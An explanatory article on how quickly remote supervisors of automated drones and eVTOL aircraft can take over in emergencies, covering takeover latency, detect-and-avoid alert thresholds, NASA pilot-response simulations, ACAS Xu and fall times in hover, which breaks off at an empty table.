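# Takeover time of remote aircraft supervisors and the time available in flight emergencies

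## What a remote supervisor does and why seconds matter

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board. The term covers delivery drones that weigh a few kilograms, fixed-wing cargo planes, and electric air taxis that take off and land vertically (eVTOLs). Someone on the ground is still responsible for each flight, and often flies simpler aircraft by hand over a radio link. A remote supervisor is the person responsible for a highly automated aircraft, who mostly watches, gives an occasional instruction and steps in when something goes wrong. Regulators and many engineers still call this person a "remote pilot".

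To step in, the supervisor has to find out that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and send it, all while the aircraft keeps moving. Some emergencies leave minutes for this, but others, such as a loss of lift close to the ground, may leave only seconds. A person can therefore serve as the safeguard for an automated aircraft only if the person and the equipment can respond in the time the emergency allows.

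### Flying by hand and supervising

A pilot flying by hand repeats a short cycle of checking what the aircraft is doing, comparing that with what it should be doing, and moving a control. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes driving as three nested loops. In the innermost loop, the driver steers and adjusts speed over milliseconds to seconds. In the middle loop, the driver carries out manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes. The outermost loop concerns the route and runs over minutes to hours.

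The same layering fits an aircraft. The inner loop keeps the wings level or, on a multirotor drone, balances the thrust of the motors many times a second. The middle loop steers the aircraft around a cloud or away from other traffic, and the outer loop gets it to its destination. Somebody who flies entirely by hand from the ground works in all three loops, using a camera picture or a direct view of the aircraft. A supervisor leaves the inner loop, and usually most of the middle one, to onboard software.

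*Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025), a NASA white paper that records the discussions of a group of specialists, notes that on some designs the remote pilot may have no inner-loop control and can influence the flight path only through high-level guidance. Taking over such an aircraft means picking a command, such as hold position, divert or land, which the automation then flies. The supervisor therefore doesn't need manual flying skills, but none of these commands will help if the aircraft can no longer keep itself upright.

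US regulation is moving toward jobs of this kind. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a proposed rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes a "flight coordinator" who would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, without needing a pilot certificate. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final rule was still under government review, four days before its statutory deadline.

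### One person, several aircraft

Engineers write 1:1 when one person looks after one aircraft and 1:N when one person supervises N aircraft. In m:N operation (read "m-to-N"), a team of m people shares a larger number of aircraft, N. The term m:N often covers both multi-aircraft arrangements, since 1:N is the case where m is 1. Under the definition Lacher records, the people are responsible and accountable for at least two aircraft in the air at the same time, while automation controls the trajectories and has authority over much of the flight, including decisions that affect safety.

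Companies are interested in m:N flights mainly because having fewer pilots per aircraft lowers the cost of each flight and lets them run more flights. When the white paper appeared in March 2025, m:N flights took place only in limited areas, under waivers or exemptions, and usually with small drones in airspace with little other traffic, such as the drone company Wing's deliveries in Dallas. Developers of larger cargo aircraft and air taxis would like to do the same in busier airspace, where a remote pilot today generally has to talk to air traffic controllers by voice. A pilot with several aircraft might then hear several controllers speaking at once on different frequencies.

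When a team has more than one pilot, one can hand an aircraft to another. Wolter and Davikoff's *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations* describes possible arrangements for large cargo aircraft, with pilot-to-aircraft ratios of 1:2, 1:5 and 2:5, in which a flight passes from a ground pilot to a pilot for the airspace around the airport and then to one for the cruise. In one scenario, a single pilot has three aircraft: one beginning its arrival at a major airport, one 50 nautical miles from a small municipal airport, and one just departing. When one of them meets a developing storm, the pilot has to agree a detour with air traffic control while the other two fly on, and must hand an aircraft to another pilot if the work becomes too much.

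Specialists differ on which aircraft to hand over. The pilots whom Wolter and Davikoff consulted mostly wanted to keep the aircraft in trouble, because a colleague would need longer to understand it than a healthy one. They made an exception when the healthy aircraft was in the more demanding airspace. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) describes a different plan at NASA's Langley Research Center, where operators hand over the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it. Either way, someone has to understand an unfamiliar aircraft at short notice. Lacher's white paper also raises the option of returning to one pilot per aircraft in emergencies, but points out that this creates a staffing problem, because a pilot has to be free and aware of the situation when needed.

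The ratio of aircraft to supervisors is only a rough guide to how hard the job is. Supervising twenty drones over empty farmland may be less work than supervising two beside an airport. According to Commercial UAV News, the NASA-sponsored working group on these operations has dropped "m:N" from its name and now also considers how dense the traffic is, how large an area the person monitors and what the person has to do.

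### In, on and out of the loop

Merat and colleagues found one of the earliest uses of the phrase "out of the loop" in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, filed by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace. Later writers used it loosely, some for a person who had let go of the controls and others for a person who had stopped paying attention. Merat and colleagues proposed definitions for drivers that combine the two. A driver who controls the vehicle and monitors the situation is in the loop, and one who monitors without controlling is on the loop. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even while holding the wheel. They treat these as levels of engagement along a continuum, since attention varies by degree.

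By these definitions, a remote supervisor of automated aircraft is at best on the loop for most of a normal flight. Supervisors are out of the loop when they are not controlling the aircraft and do not have an up-to-date understanding of its state. A supervisor's status can differ between aircraft, so someone absorbed in rerouting one of six drones may be out of the loop for the other five.

Merat and colleagues distinguish automation that a person is supposed to supervise from automation that only requires the person to answer a request for help. A person using the second kind is out of the loop by design and has no duty to watch, but Merat and colleagues add that in practice the person may still need to monitor to be ready for a request. Supervision in 1:N operation is similarly ambiguous, because "supervising" twenty aircraft can mean watching them all or waiting for one of them to raise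 an alert.

Monitoring also requires what is usually called situation awareness, which Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divided into three levels. The first is perception, such as seeing that a drone's battery voltage has dropped. The second is comprehension, such as realising that a cell is failing and that the drop is not just the effect of a cold day. The third is projection, or predicting what happens next, for instance that the drone will not reach its destination and will be over water within a minute. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* explains that each level depends on those below it. A supervisor can therefore see every number and still be unable to say where the aircraft will be in thirty seconds, and the choice of a command depends on that projection.

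### The stages between an emergency and its remedy

Between the start of an emergency and a human remedy lie eleven stages.

1. Fault: a component fails, or another aircraft's path begins to converge dangerously with this one's.
2. Onboard detection: sensors and software register the problem.
3. Downlink: a message travels to the ground over the command-and-control link, the radio or satellite connection that carries commands to the aircraft and telemetry (its stream of measurements) back.
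4. Alert: the ground station turns the message into a sound, a colour or a line of text.
5. Noticing: the supervisor becomes aware of the alert.
6. Switching: the supervisor finds the right aircraft and brings up its displays and controls.
7. Understanding: the supervisor works out what is wrong and what will follow from it.
8. Deciding: the supervisor settles on an action.
9. Entering the command: the supervisor selects it, types it or moves a control, and confirms it if the system requires that.
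10. Uplink: the command travels to the aircraft.
11. Aircraft response: the aircraft begins to carry it out.

Suppose one person supervises six cargo drones on routes across open country. The fault occurs on the fourth drone, where a battery cell starts to fail when the drone is a few hundred metres short of a wide lake. The onboard monitoring software flags the battery only after several low readings in a row, so that a single bad measurement does not set off an alarm. The downlink carries the warning to the ground station, which sounds a tone and turns one of six icons amber.

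The supervisor is talking to a controller about the second drone. They hear the tone but finish their sentence before looking across, and only then notice the amber icon. They click on it, and the map and gauges of the fourth drone replace those of the second. They read the voltage, see the shoreline on the map and realise that the drone cannot get across. It could land in a field behind it or on a small island ahead. They decide on the field, select it as the landing site and confirm. The uplink delivers the command, and the drone starts to turn.

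The supervisor performs only five of the eleven stages, from noticing a problem to entering the command. Equipment performs the other six, and a faster or better-trained supervisor cannot shorten them. If the link has failed, the sequence stops at the downlink or the uplink, and the supervisor's speed no longer matters.

Whether the supervisor is on or out of the loop also affects the human stages. If the supervisor had been following the fourth drone, they would already have known about the lake and had the drone's display open, and they might have seen the voltage sag before the tone. Because they were coming from the second drone, they had to build all three levels of situation awareness from nothing after the alert. The stages do not always happen in order. A supervisor may open the wrong aircraft and have to go back, or send a provisional command such as "hold" before understanding the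 situation.

### Takeover latency and time budget

Takeover latency is the time from the start of an emergency to the moment the aircraft begins to respond to the supervisor's command. It includes every stage on the list and any wait while the supervisor is busy with another aircraft.

The time budget also starts when the emergency begins, and it ends at the last moment when a correct command could still prevent the harm. That moment usually comes well before the harm, because the aircraft needs time and room to turn, climb or land. The drone in the example may stay in the air for another two minutes after its battery starts to fail, but the time budget runs out once the drone is too far out over the water to reach either the field or the island.

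Both intervals differ from ordinary reaction time, which is the delay between a signal and a person's response to it. In the simplest case, a person presses a button when a light comes on. They know in advance which signal to expect and what to do, so they have almost nothing to understand or decide. A supervisor may have a fast reaction time and still have a long takeover latency, because takeover latency runs from the fault, before there is any signal to react to, until the aircraft responds.

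Takeover time, a measure common in research on automated cars, runs from a request or alert to the person's first deliberate control input. It includes much of the time the person needs to respond, but excludes the time taken by onboard detection, the data link in each direction and the aircraft's own response. A short takeover time does not guarantee a timely remedy, because the first input may be wrong or may come before the person fully understands the situation.

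A human intervention can succeed only if the takeover latency is shorter than the time budget and the command is the right one. A short delay can therefore decide the outcome. In an invented example, the drone has 40 seconds from when the cell starts to fail until it is too far out, and it begins its turn after 35, so the supervisor saves it with five seconds to spare. If the conversation about the second drone had lasted ten seconds longer, the drone would have ended up in the lake, even if the supervisor had made the same correct decision just as quickly.

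The time a supervisor needs to take over varies with the person, the alert and whatever else is happening, and the time available varies with the aircraft's height, its speed and the kind of failure. Where these two ranges overlap, intervention is unreliable, and the same supervisor can succeed one day and fail another. Where even the fastest possible takeover would take longer than the time available, the supervisor cannot intervene, and only something already on board the aircraft can act in time.

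## Collision threats and the pilot response times that standards assume

When another aircraft is on a collision course, the time available to respond depends mainly on how far away the sensors detect it and how fast the two aircraft are closing. Aircraft flying straight at each other close at the sum of their speeds. The same sensor gives a much longer warning when one aircraft catches up with the other from behind, because they then close at the difference between their speeds.

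### From sensor range to seconds

Monk, Rorie and colleagues (2020), in *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, simulated a drone with a small radar that could establish a stable track on other aircraft at 3.5 nautical miles (6.5 km). In the fastest encounter, the drone flew at 100 knots towards an aircraft flying at 170 knots. Closing at 270 knots, they would cover the 3.5 nautical miles between them in about 47 seconds.

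The supervisor has less time than that, because the drone must get out of the way before the meeting point. The simulated drone could turn at 7 degrees per second, so at 100 knots it would need about 18 seconds to turn and move 2,200 feet (670 m) sideways, one of the separations that Monk and colleagues tested. Turning away also slows the approach a little. By this rough calculation, the turn has to begin within about 30 seconds of the first radar track, and that time has to cover every stage from the downlink to the uplink.

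Lighter sensors usually have a shorter range. Suppose a small drone flies at 20 metres per second and detects a light aircraft 1 km ahead, flying towards it at 60 metres per second. They close at 80 metres per second and meet after 12.5 seconds. If the drone escapes by descending 30 metres at 5 metres per second, the descent takes 6 seconds, which leaves 6.5 seconds for everything else. If the same aircraft approached from 1 km behind, the closing speed would be 40 metres per second, and 19 seconds would remain.

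These speeds are invented, but the range is realistic. Monk and colleagues cite flight tests in which a combined radar and camera system produced a stable track only at about 1 nautical mile (1.85 km). At a closing speed of 270 knots, two aircraft cover that distance in 13 seconds, and Monk and colleagues concluded that an operator would not have time to detect the conflict, choose a response and carry it out. Developers using such sensors have had to assume that the aircraft avoids traffic by itself. By comparison, the radar specified in the first phase of the US standard for larger drones has a range of at least 6.7 nautical miles, which gives 89 seconds at the same closing speed.

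### Well clear and its alerts

Pilots on board have a legal duty to see and avoid other traffic. On an uncrewed aircraft, a detect-and-avoid system replaces the pilot's view from the cockpit with sensors, software that predicts conflicts and a traffic display on the ground. It should keep the aircraft "well clear" of others, meaning far enough away in distance and time that no collision hazard develops.

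RTCA, a US organisation that develops technical standards for aviation, gave this idea numbers in DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid systems. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, set out the definition in the 2021 revision for aircraft en route that carry transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's position or altitude. Two such aircraft have lost well clear when three conditions hold at once:

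- their predicted horizontal distance at the closest point is 4,000 feet (1.2 km) or less;
- their vertical separation is 450 feet (137 m) or less;
- a measure of the remaining time, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.

Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, give the formula for modified tau. With the closing speed written as a positive number, it is

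τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

where r is the distance between the aircraft, c is the closing speed and D is 4,000 feet. At long range D hardly matters, and τ is close to r/c, the ordinary time to a meeting. D matters when two aircraft fly side by side at almost the same speed. The closing speed is then nearly zero and r/c is enormous, even if they are dangerously close. With D in the formula, τ falls to zero as soon as they come within 4,000 feet of each other, however slowly they converge.

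At a closing speed of 270 knots, τ reaches 35 seconds when the aircraft are 2.8 nautical miles apart. A drone with a radar range of 3.5 nautical miles would therefore lose well clear less than 10 seconds after the first track, although the aircraft would not meet until 47 seconds after it. For this reason, Monk and colleagues tested two smaller zones for "non-cooperative" aircraft, which have no working transponder and show up only on radar or cameras. One zone was a distance of 2,200 feet with no time condition, which leaves about 42 seconds between the first track and loss of well clear in the same encounter. The other combined 2,000 feet with a modified tau of 15 seconds, which leaves about 30 seconds if D is also 2,000 feet. The 12 military drone pilots in the simulation usually stayed well clear under both definitions, but cautions turned into urgent warnings nearly twice as often when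 the time condition applied.

When a pilot in these experiments "fails", the aircraft has lost well clear, but there is usually still time to avoid a collision. Safety studies count a near mid-air collision only when two aircraft come closer still, within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The detect-and-avoid system alerts the pilot in steps. In the short-range radar study, a "preventive" alert meant that the pilot should watch an aircraft but did not yet need to avoid it. A yellow caution, or "corrective" alert, appeared when the software predicted a loss of well clear within 60 seconds, and the pilot was supposed to agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control before flying it. A red warning appeared at 30 seconds, and the pilot was supposed to manoeuvre at once and tell the controller afterwards. Some earlier NASA experiments put the caution at 75 seconds and the warning at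 25.

If the conflict continues, a collision avoidance system may issue a resolution advisory, a last-resort instruction to climb, descend or turn. Smith (2023), writing about a related system for rotorcraft, calls the caution-level guidance "suggestive", because the pilot decides whether and when to use it. Resolution advisories are "directive", and the pilot has to comply.

### How the delays fit into the thresholds

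An alert must come early enough to allow for equipment delays, the pilot's response and the manoeuvre. According to Stroeve and colleagues, DO-365 allows up to 1 second for the downlink, 1 second for the uplink and 0.5 seconds for the traffic display. The pilot is expected to respond to a first resolution advisory in 5 seconds, and to any later advisory in the same dimension in 2.5 seconds. The aircraft should then accelerate vertically at a quarter to a third of g, or turn at 3 degrees per second. The pilot does not need a controller's approval for these manoeuvres.

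The 5 and 2.5 seconds come from a standard International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) model of how pilots in a cockpit respond to instructions to climb or descend. A remote pilot has a harder job, because the advisories may combine a turn with a climb, and the pilot also has to interpret the well-clear guidance that comes before them, choose a manoeuvre and usually ask a controller for clearance. If the controller takes too long to answer, DO-365 lets the pilot manoeuvre without clearance.

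The RTCA committee that wrote the standard received evidence on pilot response from Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*. In one NASA simulation, pilots took 8 to 10 seconds on average from a red warning to their first command. If the warning comes 25 seconds before the loss of well clear and the equipment uses its full 2.5 seconds, about 12 to 15 seconds remain for the manoeuvre, enough for a turn of roughly 40 degrees at 3 degrees per second. A pilot who takes ten seconds longer than average has time to turn only about 10 degrees.

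The caution has to come earlier because talking to a controller takes time. Santiago and Mueller (2015), in *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System’s Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, found a median response of 27 seconds when pilots obtained a clearance first. They concluded that it would be reasonable to alert pilots at least 40 seconds before the loss of well clear, and perhaps considerably earlier, to leave a buffer for difficult encounters.

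Air traffic controllers also don't want pilots to manoeuvre too early. Mueller, Isaacson and Stevens (2016), in *Air Traffic Controller Acceptability of Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Thresholds*, had 15 retired controllers manage busy simulated traffic while drone pilots requested or flew avoidance manoeuvres at different times. The controllers thought 120 seconds before the closest approach was too early and found manoeuvres at less than 90 seconds more acceptable. The study recommended that pilots wait until the other aircraft is about 80 seconds or 6 nautical miles away before asking to manoeuvre, and that they manoeuvre immediately once it is within 60 seconds and 4 nautical miles.

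With a 35-second well-clear boundary, 80 and 60 seconds before the closest approach are roughly 45 and 25 seconds before the loss of well clear. A pilot who gets a caution at 75 seconds therefore has about half a minute to study the conflict before calling the controller. An earlier alert would give more time to think, but controllers would resolve many of the conflicts it flagged by moving one of the aircraft as part of their normal work.

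### What NASA's simulations measured

In most of NASA's simulations, military drone pilots sat at a ground control station and flew a simulated aircraft, often similar to the large MQ-9 Reaper, through the busy airspace north of San Francisco. Retired air traffic controllers handled the traffic and spoke to the pilots by radio, while other staff followed a script to steer aircraft into conflict with the drone. The pilots usually also had to answer chat messages and deal with simulated equipment faults.

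Fern, Rorie and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, divided the pilot's task into eight events that they could time:

1. The alert appears.
2. The pilot tells the controller and asks for a clearance.
3. The controller gives the clearance.
4. The pilot starts entering a manoeuvre.
5. The pilot sends a first command to the aircraft.
6. The pilot sends the final command, after any corrections.
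7. The alert disappears.
8. The aircraft completes the manoeuvre.

The clock starts at the alert, as it does for takeover time. The 12 pilots did not always follow the order of the list. On average they began entering a manoeuvre 19 seconds after the alert and called the controller only after 29. They sent their final command after an average of 34 seconds with an advanced display, which recommended manoeuvres and let them try out alternatives, and after 42 seconds with a basic one. (The paper also describes this difference as about 14 seconds, which does not match its averages.)

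Most later results use the time to the first command, which is shorter because it leaves out corrections.

| Simulation | Situation | Time from alert to first command |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago and Mueller, first experiment | Pilot acted without a clearance | Median 16 seconds |
| Santiago and Mueller, first experiment | Pilot obtained a clearance | Median 27 seconds |
| Santiago and Mueller, second experiment | Pilot acted without a clearance | Median 9 seconds |
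| Santiago and Mueller, second experiment | Pilot obtained a clearance | Median 16 seconds |
| Fern | First alert was a yellow caution | Means of 18 to 27 seconds, depending on the display |
| Fern | First alert was a red warning | Means of 8 to 10 seconds |

The times vary so much partly because pilots used the time they thought they had. Fern split each response into the wait before the pilot touched the controls and the time spent entering the command. After a caution, pilots waited 10 to 21 seconds on average and then spent 6 to 10 seconds entering the command. After a red warning, they waited only 4 to 5 seconds and spent 4 to 6 seconds entering it. Response times to cautions therefore reflect procedure as much as human speed, and 20 seconds is not the fastest that a remote pilot can act.

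Pilots had to know that an encounter was urgent to respond quickly. In an earlier NASA simulation without a separate red warning, pilots waited for a controller's approval in 47% of the encounters that first triggered an alert with less than 15 seconds left. With the red warning, they waited in 20% of such encounters.

Some responses were also much slower than the averages. In Santiago and Mueller's first experiment, pilots who acted without a clearance took 20.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 13.9 seconds. Mueller, Santiago and Watza found that a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow responses, fitted their response times best. The true tail may be longer than some of these figures suggest, because Santiago and Mueller calculated response times only from encounters in which the pilot stayed well clear, which excluded pilots who responded too late.

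#### The effect of bands

Mueller and colleagues compared four displays in a study of 16 pilots. The simplest showed the other aircraft and the alerts but gave no advice on how to manoeuvre. A "vector planner" added an arrow that the pilot could turn to test a heading, and colour-coded blocks for testing altitudes. The other two used coloured bands to mark all the headings and altitudes that would lead to a conflict, so the pilot didn't have to test them one by one.

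Pilots were responsible for a loss of well clear in just under 20% of encounters when using the simplest display, about 10% when using the vector planner and 4% to 6% when using the bands. The difference between the bands and the simplest display was statistically significant.

Extra time did not make up for missing guidance. Even with the full warning of 70 to 80 seconds, pilots lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters with the simplest display, compared with 8 of 96 with the other three. Some chose a manoeuvre that was too small, and others turned back to their route before the other aircraft had passed.

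#### How much warning pilots needed

In the same experiment, the failure rate changed little as long as pilots had more than 20 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear. With less than 20 seconds, they lost well clear in 40 of 75 encounters. Of these losses, 36 came in the 60 encounters with less than 10 seconds, and the other 4 came in the 15 encounters with 10 to 20 seconds.

Santiago and Mueller found a similar threshold. In their first experiment, 16 of 18 encounters with less than about 15 seconds' warning ended in a loss of well clear. In their second, pilots with more than 20 seconds avoided a loss in 96% of encounters with non-cooperative aircraft and 93% of encounters with aircraft that had transponders. With 20 seconds or less, they avoided it in 76% and 50%, respectively. The samples are small and the displays differed, but in all of these results pilots became unreliable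 when they had less than around 15 to 20 seconds before the loss of well clear.

### Response times with ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a newer collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It provides both well-clear guidance and resolution advisories, and its advisories can call for turns as well as climbs or descents. NASA tested an early version in 2019, and *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019) SC-228 WG 1.3 Results Outbrief* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) presents the results. Sixteen active-duty drone pilots each flew four runs of about 45 minutes, with six scripted conflicts per run. Four began with a caution, and the other two were designed to trigger a resolution advisory immediately, for example by having an aircraft suddenly climb into the drone's path.

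Pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to well-clear guidance, including time spent talking to air traffic control. This was usually fast enough for aircraft with transponders, which the system could detect at 20 nautical miles. Radar detected aircraft without transponders at 6.7 nautical miles, and because they approached head-on, the caution lasted only 16 seconds on average. In 37 of 65 such encounters, a resolution advisory arrived before the pilot had manoeuvred. Pilots lost well clear in about 35% of the caution-level encounters with these aircraft, compared with 5% for aircraft with transponders, although the losses were mostly slight.

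Responses to resolution advisories were much faster, averaging 2.9 seconds for a first advisory and 2.7 seconds for later ones. Pilots responded within the assumed 5 seconds to 97% of first advisories, but within the assumed 2.5 seconds to only 70% of later ones. Stroeve and colleagues, citing the published account of the same simulation, note that individual times ranged from under 1 second to more than 10. At a closing speed of 270 knots, a pilot who takes 10 seconds instead of 5 lets the other aircraft come about 2,300 feet (700 m) closer.

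Rorie, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu*, concluded that pilots could consistently meet the 5-second requirement for first advisories. The 97% supports this, but the response times depended heavily on automation in the control station. In a preliminary test, pilots entered the commands themselves. They took about 4.5 seconds to respond to an instruction to climb or descend, more than 7 seconds for a turn and 9 seconds for both together, and they were no faster with later advisories. For the main simulation, the researchers therefore had the control station fill in the new heading or altitude automatically, so that the pilot only had to click "Send".

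The 2.8 seconds is thus the time a pilot needs to approve a command that is already on the screen. Since two thirds of the advisory encounters in the main simulation involved only turns, most responses would probably have missed the 5-second limit without this help. Smith, Rorie and colleagues report in *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting for the Airborne Collision Avoidance* that most of the pilots still wanted to make the final click themselves rather than have the aircraft carry out advisories automatically.

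A fast response also did not mean that the pilot followed every recommendation. ACAS Xu recommended four or five successive headings during a typical turn advisory, without a new sound for each change. Pilots followed the first heading in 88% to 98% of cases but the later ones in only 51%. Many explained that the aircraft was already turning in the right direction, so ignoring an update was often harmless. But a simulation in which every pilot follows every update after exactly 2.5 seconds does not match the behaviour NASA observed.

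### Replacing the standard pilot with a variable one

Designers test collision avoidance systems on far more encounters than people could fly, so they need a mathematical model of the pilot. The model of Stroeve and colleagues follows the three levels of situation awareness. The simulated pilot perceives the advisories and bands, works out which speeds and headings to avoid, and chooses a new speed or heading. Users can also make the simulated pilot respond only to vertical guidance, only to horizontal guidance, or not at all. In crewed aviation, the chance that a pilot does not respond greatly affects how well collision avoidance works, and assuming a fixed 5-second delay does not account for that chance.

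The simulated pilot's delay is a preparation time plus an action time for the first alert, and only the action time for later alerts. Asking for a clearance adds to the delay. These times are all constant under fixed settings. Under random settings, the model draws the action time from a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and keeps that value for the whole encounter, so a pilot who acts slowly on the first alert also acts slowly on later ones.

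Stroeve and colleagues tried the model on 72 encounters between two drones, both equipped with ACAS Xu. When both pilots followed the vertical and horizontal well-clear guidance, usually after a delay of 4.5 seconds, the drones lost well clear in 2.8% of encounters. Adding 10 seconds for talking to a controller raised this to 9.7%. When the pilots ignored the guidance and responded only to resolution advisories, the drones lost well clear in 75% of encounters.

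Faster pilot responses did not always give better results. In one simulated encounter, quick responses led two drones to turn away from each other, turn back towards their routes, meet a new conflict and turn away again, repeating this until the simulation ended. They kept their distance but never passed each other, a pattern computer scientists call a livelock. With the longer response delay, they did pass. Stroeve and colleagues think real pilots or controllers would probably break the pattern, which is an argument for keeping some human judgement in slower conflicts.

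They then added random errors to the sensors and ran each encounter ten times. The share of encounters with a loss of well clear fell from 2.8% to 0.8% with short delays, and from 9.7% to 4.2% with long ones. The livelock broke up in seven of ten runs. Small disturbances can change the outcome considerably, so a single run with fixed values can overstate or understate the risk. The pilots' delays stayed fixed, so these runs do not show the effect of variable pilots.

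A simple calculation with NASA's data illustrates that effect. Suppose a pilot has 30 seconds from the alert to the last useful command. In Santiago and Mueller's first experiment, pilots who acted without a clearance took 20.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 13.9 seconds. A model pilot who always takes 20.8 seconds always responds in time. If response times instead follow a lognormal distribution with the measured average and standard deviation, about 18% of responses come too late.

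### Pilots who expected traffic

The main weakness of the NASA data is that the pilots expected conflicts. They had volunteered for a study of traffic conflicts and had practised responding to them that morning. Each flew one aircraft with the traffic display in view. In the ACAS Xu simulation, a scripted conflict occurred every seven or eight minutes, and two of the six conflicts per run involved non-cooperative aircraft. Mueller and colleagues cite an RTCA estimate that a drone in normal service would meet a non-cooperative aircraft less than once in five flight hours, so the participants met them at least 13 times as often.

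Several results suggest that watching a conflict develop before the alert helped pilots. In the study by Fern, Rorie and colleagues, pilots began entering 7% of their manoeuvres before the alert appeared. Mueller and colleagues noticed that pilots with band displays watched the red areas grow towards their current heading and were ready to act at once. This may help explain why, with less than 10 seconds' warning, pilots lost well clear in 45% of encounters with the three displays that gave guidance, compared with 73% with the simplest display. In another NASA simulation described by Fern, aircraft swerved towards the drone at the last moment, so pilots could not watch the conflict develop. They again had at most 10 seconds' warning and lost well clear in 99% of those encounters. The two simulations differed in other ways too, but the gap is consistent with many of the quickest successes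 having begun before the alert.

The pilots' other tasks probably slowed them down. In the simulation with the swerving aircraft, NASA removed the busy radio frequency and the side tasks, and pilots sent a first command 7 seconds after a red warning. Fern warned that they had responded faster and more appropriately than one would expect in real operations. But answering a chat message about the aircraft one is flying distracts a pilot much less than working on a different aircraft.

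The NASA figures are best read as a lower limit for a disengaged supervisor. After a red warning, pilots took 4 to 5 seconds to touch the controls and then 4 to 6 seconds to enter a command. A supervisor using the same controls would also need 4 to 6 seconds to enter a command, but would take longer to start, because the pilots were already looking at the right aircraft and knew its route. If finding and understanding the aircraft took an extra 10 seconds, the average response to a red warning would grow from 8–10 seconds to 18–20 seconds. A warning 25 seconds before the loss of well clear would then leave 5 to 7 seconds for the link delays and the turn.

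The extra 10 seconds are a guess, since none of these simulations measured a supervisor who was attending to another aircraft or had stopped watching. For the same reason, the simulations can't be used to estimate how often such a person would miss an alert altogether. Even a small addition matters for resolution advisories. A pilot who was watching the right screen, with the command already filled in, needed 2.9 seconds on average to click "Send". Under the 5-second assumption, that leaves a supervisor about 2 seconds to notice the alert and find the right aircraft.

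## Power and control failures in hover and transition

When an aircraft loses power or control, the time available depends on its height, speed, and remaining lift and control, rather than on the range of its sensors. If its motors stop, an air taxi cruising on its wings may have a minute to reach a landing site, but one hovering above a landing pad may hit the ground within three seconds.

### Height and speed as reserves

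An aeroplane without power can maintain its speed by descending gradually. If an air taxi loses power at a height of 300 m while flying at 50 m/s, and can glide 10 m forward for each metre it descends, it will cover 3 km in about a minute. Its wings still produce lift and air still flows over its control surfaces, so the flight computer can steer it to a field.

In a hover, thrust supports the aircraft's entire weight. Without thrust the aircraft drops, and its wings can't produce enough lift to support it until it has picked up speed, which usually takes more height than it has.

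Helicopters have a partial remedy called autorotation. As the helicopter descends, air flowing up through the main rotor keeps the blades turning, and the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to soften the landing. *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions* (2020) calculated the combinations of height and forward speed from which a helicopter cannot land safely after its engine stops, even with autorotation. A safe landing meant touching down at no more than 8 feet (2.4 m) per second vertically and 6 knots forwards. Pilots call the resulting chart the height-velocity diagram and try to spend little time in its unsafe region.

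The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that very few eVTOL aircraft have rotors capable of autorotation, although winged designs can generally glide from wing-borne flight.

### The transition to wing-borne flight

The FAA's *Type Certification*, a July 2025 advisory circular on aircraft that take off vertically and cruise on wings, distinguishes three states of flight by the source of lift. An aircraft is thrust-borne when it depends mainly on its rotors, wing-borne when it depends mainly on its wings, and semi-thrust-borne when it uses both, as it does during the transition between hover and cruise.

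A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed. If a wing can carry the whole aircraft at 40 metres per second, it carries only a quarter of the weight at 20, assuming it meets the air at the same angle. The rotors must carry the other three quarters. If they stop, the aircraft has to dive to gain the missing speed, and the height this takes is at least

(40² − 20²) / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 61 m

An aircraft 50 m above the ground would therefore crash before it could glide. Drag and the pull-out from the dive would add to the 61 m.

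The way the aircraft is controlled also changes during the transition. In a hover, software steers by making some rotors produce more thrust than others. In cruise, it moves control surfaces, which need a fast airflow to work. In between, it has to combine the two methods, and on some designs it also tilts the motors from vertical to horizontal. If a tilt mechanism sticks on one side, the motors on the two sides push in different directions.

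European rules spare the crew some of this work during take-off. *VTOL.2100 Mass and centre of gravity*, a page of requirements and accepted test methods from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), allows rotors to tilt and flaps to move automatically as the aircraft accelerates. The crew should not have to make such changes until the aircraft reaches its take-off safety speed, from which it can climb even after a serious failure.

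### How quickly an aircraft falls and tips

An object that falls freely from height h reaches the ground after

t = √(2h / g)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. From 30 m this is about 2.5 seconds, and from 100 m about 4.5 seconds.

The time available to restore thrust is shorter than the time the aircraft takes to hit the ground, because it needs room to stop falling. If thrust returns at one and a half times the aircraft's weight, the aircraft slows down at half the rate at which it sped up, so stopping takes twice the distance it has already fallen. In a fall from 30 m, thrust has to return within the first 10 m, or 1.4 seconds. In a fall from 100 m, it has to return within 2.6 seconds.

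Any remaining lift makes the fall take longer. If the rotors still carry a fraction f of the weight, the aircraft accelerates downwards at only (1 − f)g.

| Height | No lift left | Half the weight still carried | 80% of the weight still carried |
|---|---|---|---|
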